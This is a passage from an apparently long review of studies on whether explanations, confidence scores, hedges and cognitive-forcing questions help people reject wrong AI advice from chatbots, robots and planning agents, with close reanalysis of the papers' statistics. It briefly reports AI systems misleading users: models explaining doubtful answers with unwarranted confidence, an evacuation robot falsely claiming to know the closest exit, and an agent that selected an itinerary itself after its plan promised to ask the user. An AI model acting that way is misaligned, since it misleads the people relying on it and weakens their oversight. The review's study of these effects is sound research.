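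Ghosh and colleagues gave 214 online participants five writing tasks, such as summarising product reviews or a council meeting. For each task, participants saw a six-step plan (four steps in the warm-up) and a draft based on it, both written by GPT-4o. The researchers had planted an error in three of the five plans and carried it over into the drafts. Participants rated how ready the plan and draft were, answered the questions for their group, rated them again and wrote feedback, which showed whether they had noticed the error.

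One group got no questions and simply clicked to proceed. The others answered these:

- *Assumptions:* participants selected at least one step of the plan and were asked which assumptions lay behind it. They could tick suggested answers or write their own.
- *What if:* participants chose the most critical step in the plan, then described what would happen if it failed or changed.
- *Both:* participants answered the assumptions questions and then the what-if questions.

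In the review task, for example, the faulty step was to emphasise the positives that users commonly mentioned, although many reviews contained complaints about lost reminders and unreliable syncing. The resulting draft for the product team presented the app as well received. A participant who selected this step could tick the assumption that keeping up the team's confidence mattered most, or the assumption that a balanced account would be more persuasive.

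Ghosh and colleagues found the lowest overreliance in the assumptions group and the highest in the what-if group, a significant difference (p = 0.008 after correction for multiple comparisons). They conclude that questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively. However, neither group differed significantly from the people who got only a "Proceed" button and no questions, so it remains unclear whether either kind of question works better than none.

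The assumptions group showed no sign of simply rejecting more plans. It had the lowest rate of finding fault with the two error-free plans, though the differences between groups on this measure were not significant.

A statistical model in the paper's appendix, which adjusts for differences between participants and tasks, seems to contradict the main result. It estimates accuracy at 33% in the assumptions group, 52% without questions and 58% in the what-if group. Most likely, the model predicts wrong feedback instead of right feedback, because it also reverses which tasks were harder, and subtracting its accuracy figures from 100% would restore the order of the groups in the main text. If so, the assumptions questions might have led to higher accuracy than no questions after all. But the appendix reports that difference as significant in one place (p = 0.002) and not significant in another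 (p = 0.33), so it can't show whether they did.

The questions took little effort. Average workload did not differ significantly between the groups, although participants found the assumptions questions less demanding than the two sets together. Participants who answered both sets rated the questions more helpful than did those who answered only one set, but the extra questions did not significantly reduce overreliance. A designer who relied on user ratings would therefore choose the longest version without evidence that it helps users catch more errors.

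In separate interviews, 12 people tried working with the assumptions questions, with the what-if questions and without questions. Only one preferred no questions, a more favorable response to the questions than the meal experiment would suggest. Several went back to source material they had skimmed. One was unsure how to start checking a draft until they returned to a step of the plan because of the assumptions question and noticed that the AI had assumed access to information it did not have.

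Each assumptions question concerned a step that was in the plan, so none could point to a missing step. The planted error in the council task was an omission of this kind, because the request asked for action items and the plan never mentioned them. Omissions are also the fault that readers of AI reasoning notice least. Asking people to list what they want before they see the plan might help more, but Ghosh and colleagues did not try it.

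Participants had also seen the finished draft before they answered any questions. A bad draft is easy to discard, and its flaws can reveal the fault in the plan. Someone who approves a plan before a software agent carries it out has no draft to look at and may not be able to undo the result.

### Partial answers, clinical decisions and repeated use

Another way to make people think is to give them only part of the answer. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, summarises a study in which partial solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, and complete solutions reduced it further. This fits the maze experiments, in which people rejected wrong answers when they could see the whole path. Hiding part of a solution may encourage people to work it out, but it also removes material they could check.

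The same paper reports a study in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing designs did not reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. Thinking longer may not help much in such a task, because people have no equivalent of the meal photograph to check a forecast of future violence against.

It is also not known whether forcing keeps working once people are used to it. Bo and colleagues expect users to learn to ignore a fixed disclaimer, as hospital staff do with alarms that sound too often, and they suggest varying the warning or showing it only when errors are likely. They did not test this. Their sessions typically took about ten minutes, the meal experiment about 15 minutes and the planning experiment about an hour. An office worker, by contrast, might see the same question about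 assumptions several times a day for months.

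## Do stated uncertainty and counterarguments help people reject wrong advice?

Cognitive forcing changes what people must do before they accept advice. Two other remedies add information to the advice itself. The system can state how likely its answer is to be wrong, or it can include arguments against the answer.

### Why didn't confidence scores improve decisions?

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 online participants to predict whether people in 1994 census data earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about each person, such as age, occupation and marital status, and how often people with each attribute earned that much. After 20 practice cases, they judged 40 more. They answered alone first, then chose between their own prediction and a model's. Half also saw the model's confidence,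 expressed as how many times out of 10 it was right about similar people.

These scores were accurate when Zhang and colleagues checked them against the model's results. They chose equal numbers of cases from five confidence bands between 50% and 100%, so participants saw many cases that were difficult for the model. Across all the chosen cases, the model was right 75% of the time and participants working alone were right 65% of the time.

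When participants could see the model's confidence scores, they switched to its prediction more often if its confidence was above 80%, whereas without the scores they switched about equally often at every confidence level. Zhang and colleagues call this effect trust calibration, though they measured reliance. But the scores did not significantly improve the accuracy of participants' final predictions.

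One reason is that on yes-or-no questions, the model is right in most disagreements within any confidence band where it is more accurate than the person. When the two disagree, exactly one of them is right. Within a band, let a be the model's accuracy, h the person's accuracy, and b the share of cases that both get right. Only the model is right in a − b of the cases, and only the person in h − b, so the model's share is larger whenever a is larger than h.

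Participants were less accurate than the model in every confidence band, even the lowest, so someone who knew only the model's confidence would have done best to follow it every time. At high confidence, participants and the model already mostly agreed, so switching to the model's answer more often changed few predictions.

A confidence score should be more useful to people who know something the model does not. Zhang and colleagues tried to create this situation by training a second model without marital status, the most informative fact, and telling participants that the model lacked it. But this model was almost as accurate as the first (83% versus 84% on ordinary cases), and participants' results did not change significantly. In a follow-up, nine people saw a chart instead of a confidence score, showing how much each fact had contributed to the prediction. They did not adjust their reliance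 to the model's confidence, but the group was too small to rule out a benefit.

### What calibrated confidence leaves out

Confidence is calibrated if it matches the share of answers that are right. Of all the answers a system gives with 80% confidence, for example, 80% should be right. Here is an invented system that meets this standard:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
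| 90% | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 20 |

The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts the answers into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (nₘ/N) × |confₘ − accₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m, N is the total, and confₘ and accₘ are the group's average confidence and accuracy. The invented system has an ECE of zero. If a reader thought every answer had an 85% chance of being right, the reader's ECE would be 0.10, because only 75% of the answers are right.

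But a system that stated 75% confidence in all 100 answers would also have an ECE of zero, and its scores would not help anyone find the errors. Researchers therefore also use the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The system in the table scores 0.70, and the one that always states 75% scores 0.5.

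Someone who rechecked every answer marked 60% and accepted every answer marked 90% would review 20 of the 25 errors and miss the other five. They could infer from the scores that about five of the 50 high-confidence answers are wrong, but not which five. A model that misreads a question, for instance, may assign a high probability to an answer that fits its misreading. Its stated confidence would then make the mistake harder to catch.

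In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), language models rated their confidence in their answers as high, medium or low. They seldom chose low, and the ratings did not predict whether the answers were right. However, when leading commercial models reported higher confidence, their explanations were more helpful for predicting their behaviour. A model that states high confidence may therefore describe its behaviour accurately and still give a wrong answer.

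### What readers infer from a language model's explanation

Language models also have an internal confidence, the probability they assign to their chosen answer, which users rarely see. It often tracks accuracy better than the ratings a model gives in words. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared this internal confidence with what people infer from the model's text.

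The two main experiments had 301 participants. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions ranging from high-school to professional level, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. In the first experiment, participants read the models' ordinary explanations. In the second, the models wrote that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of the answer. The table includes the results for cases where this wording matched the model's internal confidence.

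| Confidence in the answers | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error (lower is better)** | | | |
| Model's internal confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Readers of ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| Readers of matching hedges | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| **AUC (higher is better)** | | | |
| Model's internal confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| Readers of ordinary explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
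| Readers of matching hedges | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

Readers of ordinary explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. On the multiple-choice questions, they also greatly overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made readers more confident without improving their judgement. AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is A".

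Matching hedges closed part of the gap, but no participant used a system whose hedges followed its internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues showed people hedges of all three strengths regardless of the model's confidence, then kept only the ratings where hedge and confidence matched. They also chose the cut-offs between low, medium and high confidence that gave the best results on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the AUC was 0.649 and the calibration error 0.203, a little over half the improvement in the table. Another experiment with 81 people, in which the models reworded their ordinary explanations, produced similar results.

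Better estimates of the model's accuracy did not lead to better answers. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answers, which agreed with the model's 82% of the time. When they disagreed, participants were right 33% of the time and the model 39%. Picking at random among the other three options would have been right about 20% of the time, so participants knew something, but less than the model. Their accuracy did not improve in the cases with matching hedges either.

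Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why models explain doubtful answers so confidently. Developers train models on people's preferences, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. A model also writes its explanation after choosing an answer, so it may produce whatever text makes that answer seem most likely. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) also finds that language models systematically fail to convey their uncertainty, and warns that people may rely on wrong answers as a result.

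### Do people act on hedges?

People seem to rank verbal hedges in roughly the intended order. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024), 94 people assigned probabilities to 14 expressions such as "very likely" and "very unlikely". The study used statements that participants could not verify, so that their own knowledge would not influence the numbers. On average, the probabilities rose steadily as the expressions became more confident.

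In a preregistered experiment, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024, *I'm Not Sure, But…*) asked 404 participants medical questions, with or without help from a fictional search engine built on a language model. When the system's answers contained first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but…", participants had less confidence in it and agreed with it less often. Their own answers were also more accurate, apparently because they accepted fewer wrong answers from the system, though they still accepted some.

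This result is better than those of the income and multiple-choice experiments, where accuracy did not improve. Hedges can improve decisions when people have a reasonable chance of finding the right answer after rejecting the system's. But people could not use hedges to decide which answers to reject if the system hedged every answer, and they would be misled if it hedged correct answers instead of incorrect ones.

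Some ways of displaying uncertainty can also backfire. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared uncertainty ratings for the whole answer, for individual words or word fragments (token level), and for the relationships stated in the answer (relation level). Token-level ratings made people agree with the AI more often overall without helping them detect errors. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, however, highlighting doubtful words reduced acceptance of wrong advice, so the effect of marking words seems to depend on the task or the design.

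Showing people relation-level uncertainty ratings did not change how often they agreed with the AI, but they clicked fewer links and searched the web less. They seem to have used the ratings in place of outside checks. This is worrying because outside evidence can expose errors even when the system reports low uncertainty.

### Arguments for and against every answer

A system can add counterarguments to every answer, whatever its confidence, so they avoid this limitation. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, showing people the case for a second answer did not make them more accurate. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports a more encouraging result on problems that most participants could not solve.

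High-school graduates recruited online each saw eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. DeepSeek R1, a language model, had answered four of the problems correctly and four incorrectly. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the other four varied. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

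The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

- *Answer only:* the problem and R1's answer.
- *Reasoning trace:* the working text that R1 had generated before its answer.
- *Summary:* a shorter version of the trace, written by GPT-4o mini.
- *One-sided explanation:* an argument that the answer was right, written afterwards by another model, DeepSeek V3.
- *Two-sided explanation:* reasons why the answer might be right and reasons why it might be wrong, also written by DeepSeek V3.

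The table shows the reported acceptance rates and the discriminability d' and criterion c calculated from them. The last column gives the share of cases in which participants found the text helped them understand how the AI reached its answer.

| Condition | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | d' | c | Found the text helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 | – |
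| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 | 56.5% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 | 64.0% |
| One-sided | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 | 83.0% |
| Two-sided | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 | 72.4% |

Palod and colleagues' figures do not support two of their conclusions well. The first is that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations make people accept answers whether or not they are right. The second is that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

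The trace raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. Rates derived from the precision and recall in another of the paper's tables are slightly different: people accepted about 53% of wrong answers with the answer alone and 55% with the trace, a negligible difference. One-sided explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong answers by 4.

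Palod and colleagues also define "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It was 47.3% when participants saw only the answer and between 40.9% and 43.9% with the four kinds of text. By this measure, every kind of text reduced false trust, although the researchers write that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased it. They suggest that participants who saw only the answer knew too little to judge it. That may well be true, but it would mean that the texts gave the other participants some useful information.

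Two-sided explanations produced the lowest acceptance of wrong answers. But people distinguished right answers from wrong ones about equally well with two-sided explanations (d' = 0.54, 60.4% of judgements correct) and with the trace (d' = 0.57, 60.5% correct). People who saw the trace were more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. Summaries, like two-sided explanations, increased acceptance of right answers and reduced acceptance of wrong ones.

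### How much can 25 people per condition show?

The paper's appendix compares each of the other conditions with the two-sided explanation. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.73 times higher with a one-sided explanation than with a two-sided one (p = 0.017). These odds did not differ significantly between the two-sided explanation and either the answer alone (p = 0.156) or the trace (p = 0.139).

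Participants judged correctly 60.4% of the time with two-sided explanations and 53.1% with the answer alone (p = 0.032). However, a simpler comparison of these two figures gives a 95% confidence interval from 2.6 points worse to 17.0 points better with two-sided explanations. The appendix reports 12 comparisons of accuracy and acceptance rates, and neither of the two significant results would remain significant after a standard correction for that many tests.

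Palod and colleagues' warning about explanations requires comparing the trace and the one-sided explanation with the answer alone, but they report no test of either comparison. A rough calculation that treats all the judgements as independent gives a range for the effect of one-sided explanations on wrong answers, from a 10-point decrease to an 18-point increase. This range includes both no effect and the 4.6-point increase in Kim, Vaughan and colleagues' trivia experiment.

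The study gives some reason to prefer two-sided explanations to one-sided ones when an AI is often wrong. It gives much weaker evidence that two-sided explanations are better than no explanation, and no evidence that they help people tell right answers from wrong ones better than the reasoning trace does.

### What made the texts persuasive?

Participants were most likely to find that the one-sided explanation helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, even though a different model wrote it after R1 had answered. They were least likely to find the trace helpful for this, although it was the only text R1 produced while working out its answer.

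When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they did not, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. Participants may have taken a muddled trace as a sign that the answer might be wrong, and a polished explanation would have removed that sign. But they rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called it unhelpful because they had already rejected the answer.

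The paper's sample problem shows a weakness of the two-sided format. R1 had correctly evaluated an integral, and DeepSeek V3 had to explain why the answer might be wrong. It listed possible mistakes, such as misapplying a symmetry rule or getting a sign wrong, but did not show that R1 had made any of them. A reader could raise similar doubts about almost any calculation. Counterarguments can help people tell right answers from wrong ones only if they are noticeably more convincing when the answer is wrong.

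Counterarguments may also lead people to misjudge answers they could have judged correctly without them. Among participants who said they knew the solution immediately, 80% of judgements were correct with the answer alone and 62% with two-sided explanations. Few participants claimed to know a solution, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

As with cognitive forcing, the benefit depends on how often the system is wrong. If the acceptance rates in the table held, people would judge more answers correctly with the trace than with the two-sided explanation whenever the AI was right more than about half the time. If the AI was right 90% of the time, they would judge about 72% of answers correctly with the trace and 66% with the two-sided explanation. They would still accept fewer wrong answers with the two-sided explanation.

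## Do people follow robots and software agents because these explain themselves?

In most of the experiments so far, a system answered a question and a person accepted or rejected the answer. Robots and software agents act, so people can also rely on them by following them, approving a step, or not intervening.

No study described here cleanly combines a system that is sometimes wrong, a record of what people do when it is wrong, and a comparison group without explanations. Studies of a car assistant and two planning systems recorded what people did when the system was wrong. Studies of an evacuation robot and a medication robot recorded whether people sided with the robot, but did not establish that the robot was wrong. The other studies mainly measured attitudes.

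### A robot against a crowd, and against a memory

In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) put online participants in a simulated office. A robot first led them to a meeting room by an obviously roundabout route, including a figure of eight around some cubicles, to show them it could make mistakes. Then an emergency began, with a countdown on the screen. A crowd of animated characters ran towards an exit on the left, while the robot pointed to one on the right.

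The robot asked participants to follow it, either without a reason or with one of three reasons. Each version had about 60 participants. The figure for a silent robot comes from an earlier experiment in the same simulation.

| Robot's message | Followed the robot |
|---|---|
| None | 11.9% |
| Request without a reason | 22.0% |
| "because I am a robot" | 25.0% |
| "because I am an emergency robot" | 31.7% |
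| "because I know the closest exit" | 44.1% |

Nayyar and colleagues state in their abstract that explanations, even uninformative ones, make people more likely to follow the robot. Their data support this only weakly. The difference between the silent robot and the one that said "because I am a robot" was not statistically significant, as they acknowledge in their conclusion, and the two groups came from separate experiments. A fairer test compares a request that includes an empty reason with the same request without a reason, and that difference was only three percentage points.

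The content of the message seems to have mattered more. Twice as many people followed the robot when it claimed to know the closest exit as when it gave no reason, a significant difference. But the claim was misleading, because both exits were equally far away. Participants could not check it before choosing. They also lost nothing by believing it, so the experiment measured compliance rather than overreliance.

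A longer explanation was no more persuasive. In a second experiment with 116 people, the robot added that it knew where the emergency was and could use its camera to find the closest unblocked exit. This explanation persuaded 38.6% of participants, while the short claim about the closest exit persuaded 42.4%. Evacuation also took about seven seconds longer with the longer explanation. Nayyar and colleagues had planned to repeat the work with physical robots but could not because of the pandemic. They expect empty reasons to have more influence in a real evacuation because people are under more stress.

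A home robot may contradict its user's memory. In *Who Should I Believe?*, Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) showed 176 online participants a video in which a robot head reminded someone to take their medication at 4 pm, but the person remembered the time as 5 pm. In the low-transparency version, the robot only stated the time. In the high-transparency version, it cited its records, which mentioned an iPad and a family sharing account. Participants then said what they would do in that person's place.

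Of the 166 participants who chose one of the two times, 68% chose the robot's. The share was 73% at low transparency and 63% at high transparency, a difference that could be due to chance. A rough 95% confidence interval for the explanation's effect runs from 25 points lower to 3 points higher, so the study gives no sign that explaining made people follow the robot more. A friendlier robot that greeted the user and recalled earlier conversations made no significant difference either.

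The explanation did change what people thought had gone wrong:

| Most likely cause, according to participants | Low transparency | High transparency | Chose the robot's time (both versions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own mistake | 50% | 22% | 87% |
| A fault in the robot | 20% | 19% | 46% |
| Someone else changed the information | 5% | 35% | 34% |
| A clock change | 13% | 6% | 63% |

The records gave people a specific reason to doubt the schedule, namely that another member of the household might have edited it. People who suspected this were much less likely to choose the robot's time, although a third of them still did.

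Wang and colleagues call the general preference for the robot's time overtrust. The study doesn't justify that term, because it never established whether the robot or the memory was right. Participants weighed the robot's time against a fictional stranger's memory, not their own, and many people would reasonably trust a written schedule over that. They also made their choice in a questionnaire, without taking any medication.

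### Wrong directions from a car

In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability*, Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2025) had participants direct a simulated self-driving car through a seven-by-seven-block city grid, where roadblocks left one best route. At each junction, an assistant suggested a direction and explained why. About 30% of the time, it suggested the opposite of the best direction. A wrong turn led to a roadblock or a much longer route, so participants usually found out about their mistakes.

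The researchers measured "inappropriate compliance", the share of wrong suggestions that participants accepted, which is the same as the rate of overreliance. They had taught participants that an irrelevant detail in an explanation, such as a mention of the weather, meant the suggestion was wrong. The experiment therefore tested how well people spot a known warning sign in different formats. Outside the laboratory, a system's mistakes seldom come with such a reliable sign.

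Thirty people, mostly students, used three kinds of explanation: a sentence, a picture of the street with the relevant regions highlighted, and a decision tree (a chart of yes-or-no tests leading to the suggestion). They accepted significantly fewer wrong suggestions with sentences than with highlighted pictures, and liked sentences best. Decision trees took longest to read and were the least popular, but people who made a mistake with a tree were less likely to make another at the next junction. Silva and colleagues suggest trees make it easier to see why the last decision was wrong.

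People's preferences did not predict which format worked best for them. In a second study with 60 people, Silva and colleagues therefore compared ways of choosing the format for each person. The assistant kept two sets of probabilities for the three formats. One favoured the formats that the person had said they wanted to see again, and the other favoured those with which the person had made few mistakes. A "balanced" assistant mixed them:

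chance of showing a format = λ × (chance based on preference) + (1 − λ) × (chance based on performance)

A neural network, trained partly on data from the first study, predicted which way the person would turn, and λ was the probability it gave to the correct turn. When λ was 0.8, preference counted most, but when it was 0.2, the assistant mostly chose a format that had helped the person avoid mistakes.

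Participants accepted significantly more wrong suggestions and took longer routes when the assistant followed only their preferences than when it balanced the two aims. They gave the preference-only assistant more positive feedback during the drive, but seemed to rate it lower afterwards. A designer who chose formats by asking users what they liked would therefore have increased overreliance. The evidence is thin, because each participant compared the balanced assistant with only one of four alternatives, with about 15 people per comparison, and the p-values were between 0.02 and 0.04.

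The balanced assistant did no better than one that always showed sentences. Setting λ also required the best direction at every junction, and an assistant with that information could simply give the right direction.

Both studies show that overreliance varies with the form of an explanation. Neither had a group without explanations, so they don't show whether people would have followed fewer wrong directions if the assistant had given no reasons.

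### Does trust follow what makes a robot work?

Many robot studies only ask people how much they trust the robot. Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019) did this in *A tale of two explanations* with a robot that opens medicine bottles with safety caps. The robot had learned from 64 demonstrations by people wearing a glove with force sensors, and different people later judged it.

The robot combined two models. A symbolic planner had learned which sequences of actions open a bottle, such as grasp, push, twist and pull. A haptic model predicted the next action from the forces on the gripper. As explanations, the planner could produce a live diagram of the planned steps, and the haptic model could produce a live picture of the gripper coloured by force.

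Edmonds and colleagues randomly assigned 150 people to five groups. Each group watched the robot succeed once and fail once, with or without an explanation beside the video, and rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted its ability to open a bottle. They then watched a new video without explanations and predicted the robot's next action from eight options. The averages below are from *Supplementary Materials for A tale of two explanations* (2019).

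| Explanation | Trust (0–100) | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7 | 48.1% |
| Planned steps | 81.9 | 64.1% |
| Forces | 75.7 | 54.1% |
| Planned steps and forces | 82.6 | 64.4% |
| Written summary after the video | 70.1 | 59.3% |

Edmonds and colleagues conclude that the components that raise trust most are not necessarily those that make the robot perform best. Some of their results fit this. For the bottle with the most complex lock, the haptic model was more successful than the planner, yet showing people the forces did not significantly raise trust. The robot performed significantly better with the two models combined than with the planner alone, but showing people the forces as well as the planned steps raised trust by less than one point.

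However, the combined model performed best, and its explanation also received the highest trust rating. When used alone, the planner and the haptic model did not differ significantly in performance over all five bottles. The experiment therefore shows that people's trust can fail to reflect how much a component contributes, but it does not show that people trusted the worse component more because it was worse.

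The predictions are more informative than the ratings because they test whether people understood the robot. Edmonds and colleagues treat them as a second measure of trust, but this is doubtful. People who read the written summary predicted the robot's actions significantly better than those given no explanation, but did not trust it more. An explanation can therefore improve understanding without increasing trust. The researchers did not ask people to predict when the robot would fail or to decide whether to let it continue, so the study cannot show whether the extra trust led to overreliance.

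Ratings can also miss changes that appear in behaviour. In *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot*, Rosenthal and Carter (2020) had people supervise a robot while doing another task, and inferred their trust from their behaviour. An explanation made a difference at first, but the effect faded over repeated trials, and people's survey answers did not reflect the change in their trust. A single rating after two videos may therefore be a poor guide to the trust of someone who works with the robot every day. The same applies to LeMasurier (2024), who found that people considered a robot more intelligent and trustworthy if it predicted and explained problems in advance than if it explained failures afterwards.

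### When the plan looks right

A software agent can carry out a request by calling other programs, for instance to transfer money or book a hotel. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people catch an agent's mistakes when they can change its plan or supervise its actions. 248 online participants worked through six everyday requests with an agent based on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that current ones far surpass. All actions took place in a simulation.

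The agent turned each main step of the plan into one action. The experiment had four groups of 60 to 64 people. One group could add, delete, split or rewrite steps before the agent began. Another could supervise the actions, approving each one, asking for a change or specifying a different action. A third group could do both, and the fourth could do neither. Participants earned five pence for every good plan and every correct result.

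He and colleagues chose three requests for which the agent's plan was flawed and three for which it was correct, and asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome. We calculate from the group averages that the 127 people who could not edit the plans trusted them about 87% of the time, whether the plans were flawed or correct, so d', which measures how well their trust distinguished the two, was about zero.

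People were less careless than this result suggests. One flawed plan, for paying a credit card bill, lacked a step to look up the full card number, but the agent still completed the request in more than 70% of cases without changes to the plan. Trusting that plan was usually justified. The currency exchange plan is a clearer case of misplaced trust. The user wanted to buy euros and sell dollars, and the plan described both transactions correctly but put them under one main step. Because the agent could perform only one action per step, it bought the euros and stopped. The agent never completed the request with the original plan, yet between 80% and 89% of the people who could not edit the plan trusted it.

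A tutorial had explained that each step could contain only one action, so participants could have spotted the problem. But the plan made sense in ordinary language, and only someone who remembered how the agent converted text into actions would have known to split the step.

The table shows how often the agent produced a correct result.

| Request | No involvement | Supervise actions | Edit plan | Both |
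|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card bill (flawed plan) | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Book a television repair (flawed plan) | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Set alarms (correct plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Book flights (correct plan) | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan (correct plan) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

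Involving people did not significantly improve the average result. Editing fixed a few currency exchanges, but it made correct plans worse, and people who could edit the alarm plan were significantly less likely to end up with the right alarms. Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, and 114 of the 124 who could supervise the actions intervened at least once, but they often changed the wrong things.

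In the Japan trip task, an error could get past someone who approved every action. The plan was correct, but the agent usually selected an itinerary that did not match the request. Supervision raised the success rate from 6% to 23%, so more than three quarters of the people who could have stopped the agent still got a wrong result. Checking took effort because the request contained 11 details, including seven attractions, a date for one of them and a limit on hotel prices. In the group with no involvement, at least 57% of participants said they trusted the outcome of this task even though it was wrong.

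The plan for this trip was also misleading about what the agent would do. According to the plan, the agent would show the user the itineraries and ask them to choose one. In the automatic run printed in the paper's appendix, the agent selected the first itinerary itself. A user who approved the plan would have expected another chance to check the agent's work. Even when the plan had the top quality rating, the agent produced a wrong result in 235 of 717 cases, mostly because it entered a wrong detail or failed to produce a valid action. A user who approves a good plan therefore still has reason to check what the agent does.

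He and colleagues suggest that the plans' clear structure and plausible wording misled people. One participant wrote that they had "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". This explanation is reasonable, but everyone in the experiment saw a plan, so the results cannot show whether people would have caught more errors without one. Participants also had nothing to direct them to a particular step, unlike those in Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, who were asked questions about assumptions. Once the agent had started, participants could not return to the plan, so someone who noticed that the currency transaction was missing could not add it.

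### An explanation that includes the verdict

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, report a more favourable result for explanations. In their preliminary study, 30 online participants judged plans for a robot that had to move balls between rooms with two grippers. Each participant saw two plans from each of four planners. One planner was a conventional search program whose plans were always right. The other three used a language model, and each gave one right plan and one wrong one. Participants accepted or rejected each plan, rated their trust on a seven-point scale, and earned a bonus for correct judgements.

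Participants correctly judged 88% of one language-model planner's plans when they also received an explanation, compared with 76% for the same kind of planner without explanations (p = 0.020). Trust did not differ significantly.

However, the researchers wrote these explanations and included the verdict in each one. For a wrong plan, for example, they wrote that it was wrong because the robot had failed to move a certain ball. Participants therefore had the answer before they decided, and they still misjudged about one plan in eight. With the plain planner, they had to work out the answer and learned the verdict only after deciding. The comparison shows that true information about errors helps, but not what would happen with reasons that a language model writes to support its own plan.

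Half of these explanations exposed a mistake, so it is also unsurprising that they did not raise trust. Chen and colleagues suggest that such explanations may help people adjust their trust to what the planner can do.

The fourth planner let participants choose one of two lines in the plan, and the same model then rewrote the plan from that line on. Trust after the revision averaged 4.45, compared with 3.85 for the plain planner, while correct judgements fell to 69%. Neither difference was significant. Chen and colleagues suspect that people assumed the revision had fixed the plan and examined it less critically. The trust ratings are also hard to compare. People using the plain planner gave theirs just after learning whether its plan was right, and half the time it was wrong, whereas those who revised a plan were not told whether it was right before rating their trust. Their trust may therefore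 have been higher because they had not been told of any errors, rather than because they had revised the plan.

Explanations like the ones in this study are realistic only where a program can check the plan. In the ball-moving task, the starting position, the permitted actions and the goal are written in a formal language, so a program can follow the plan step by step and report where it fails. Someone who asks an agent to arrange a holiday gives it no such description. The agent would have to write down the goal from its own reading of the request, and if it had misread it, a plan for the wrong holiday would pass the check.

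## Can a teacher tell from an explanation that a robot has learned the wrong task?

A robot that learns by watching a person can misunderstand its task, just as a software agent can misread a request and produce a sound plan for the wrong holiday. The robot gets no written description of the task, so it has to infer what the person wants from a few examples. The person then has to judge from its behaviour or its explanation whether it inferred correctly.

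### How a robot gets from examples to a goal

In learning from demonstration, a person performs a task a few times, for instance by guiding a robot's arm, and the robot generalises to new situations. In *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024) distinguish two common approaches. Imitation learning copies what the person did in each situation, including their mistakes, and works poorly when the situation changes. Reward learning tries to recover why the person acted that way and represents this as a reward function, a numerical score that the robot then tries to maximise. This can generalise better, but it needs a lot of data and relies on assumptions about how people behave.

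Reward learning typically has four steps:

1. The person demonstrates the task, and the robot records the movements.
2. The software describes each recording by its features, which are measurable aspects of the task such as the angle of a cup or the length of a route.
3. It searches for weights on these features that give the demonstrated behaviour at least as high a score as the alternatives.
4. In a new situation, the robot takes the actions that these weights score highest.

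The third step seldom has a single answer. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, sets out the condition that a demonstration places on the weights. Let w be the list of weights, and let μ(shown) and μ(other) be the feature totals of the demonstrated behaviour and of an alternative from the same starting point. Then

w · (μ(shown) − μ(other)) ≥ 0

Any weights that satisfy this for every alternative fit the demonstration, and there are usually many of them.

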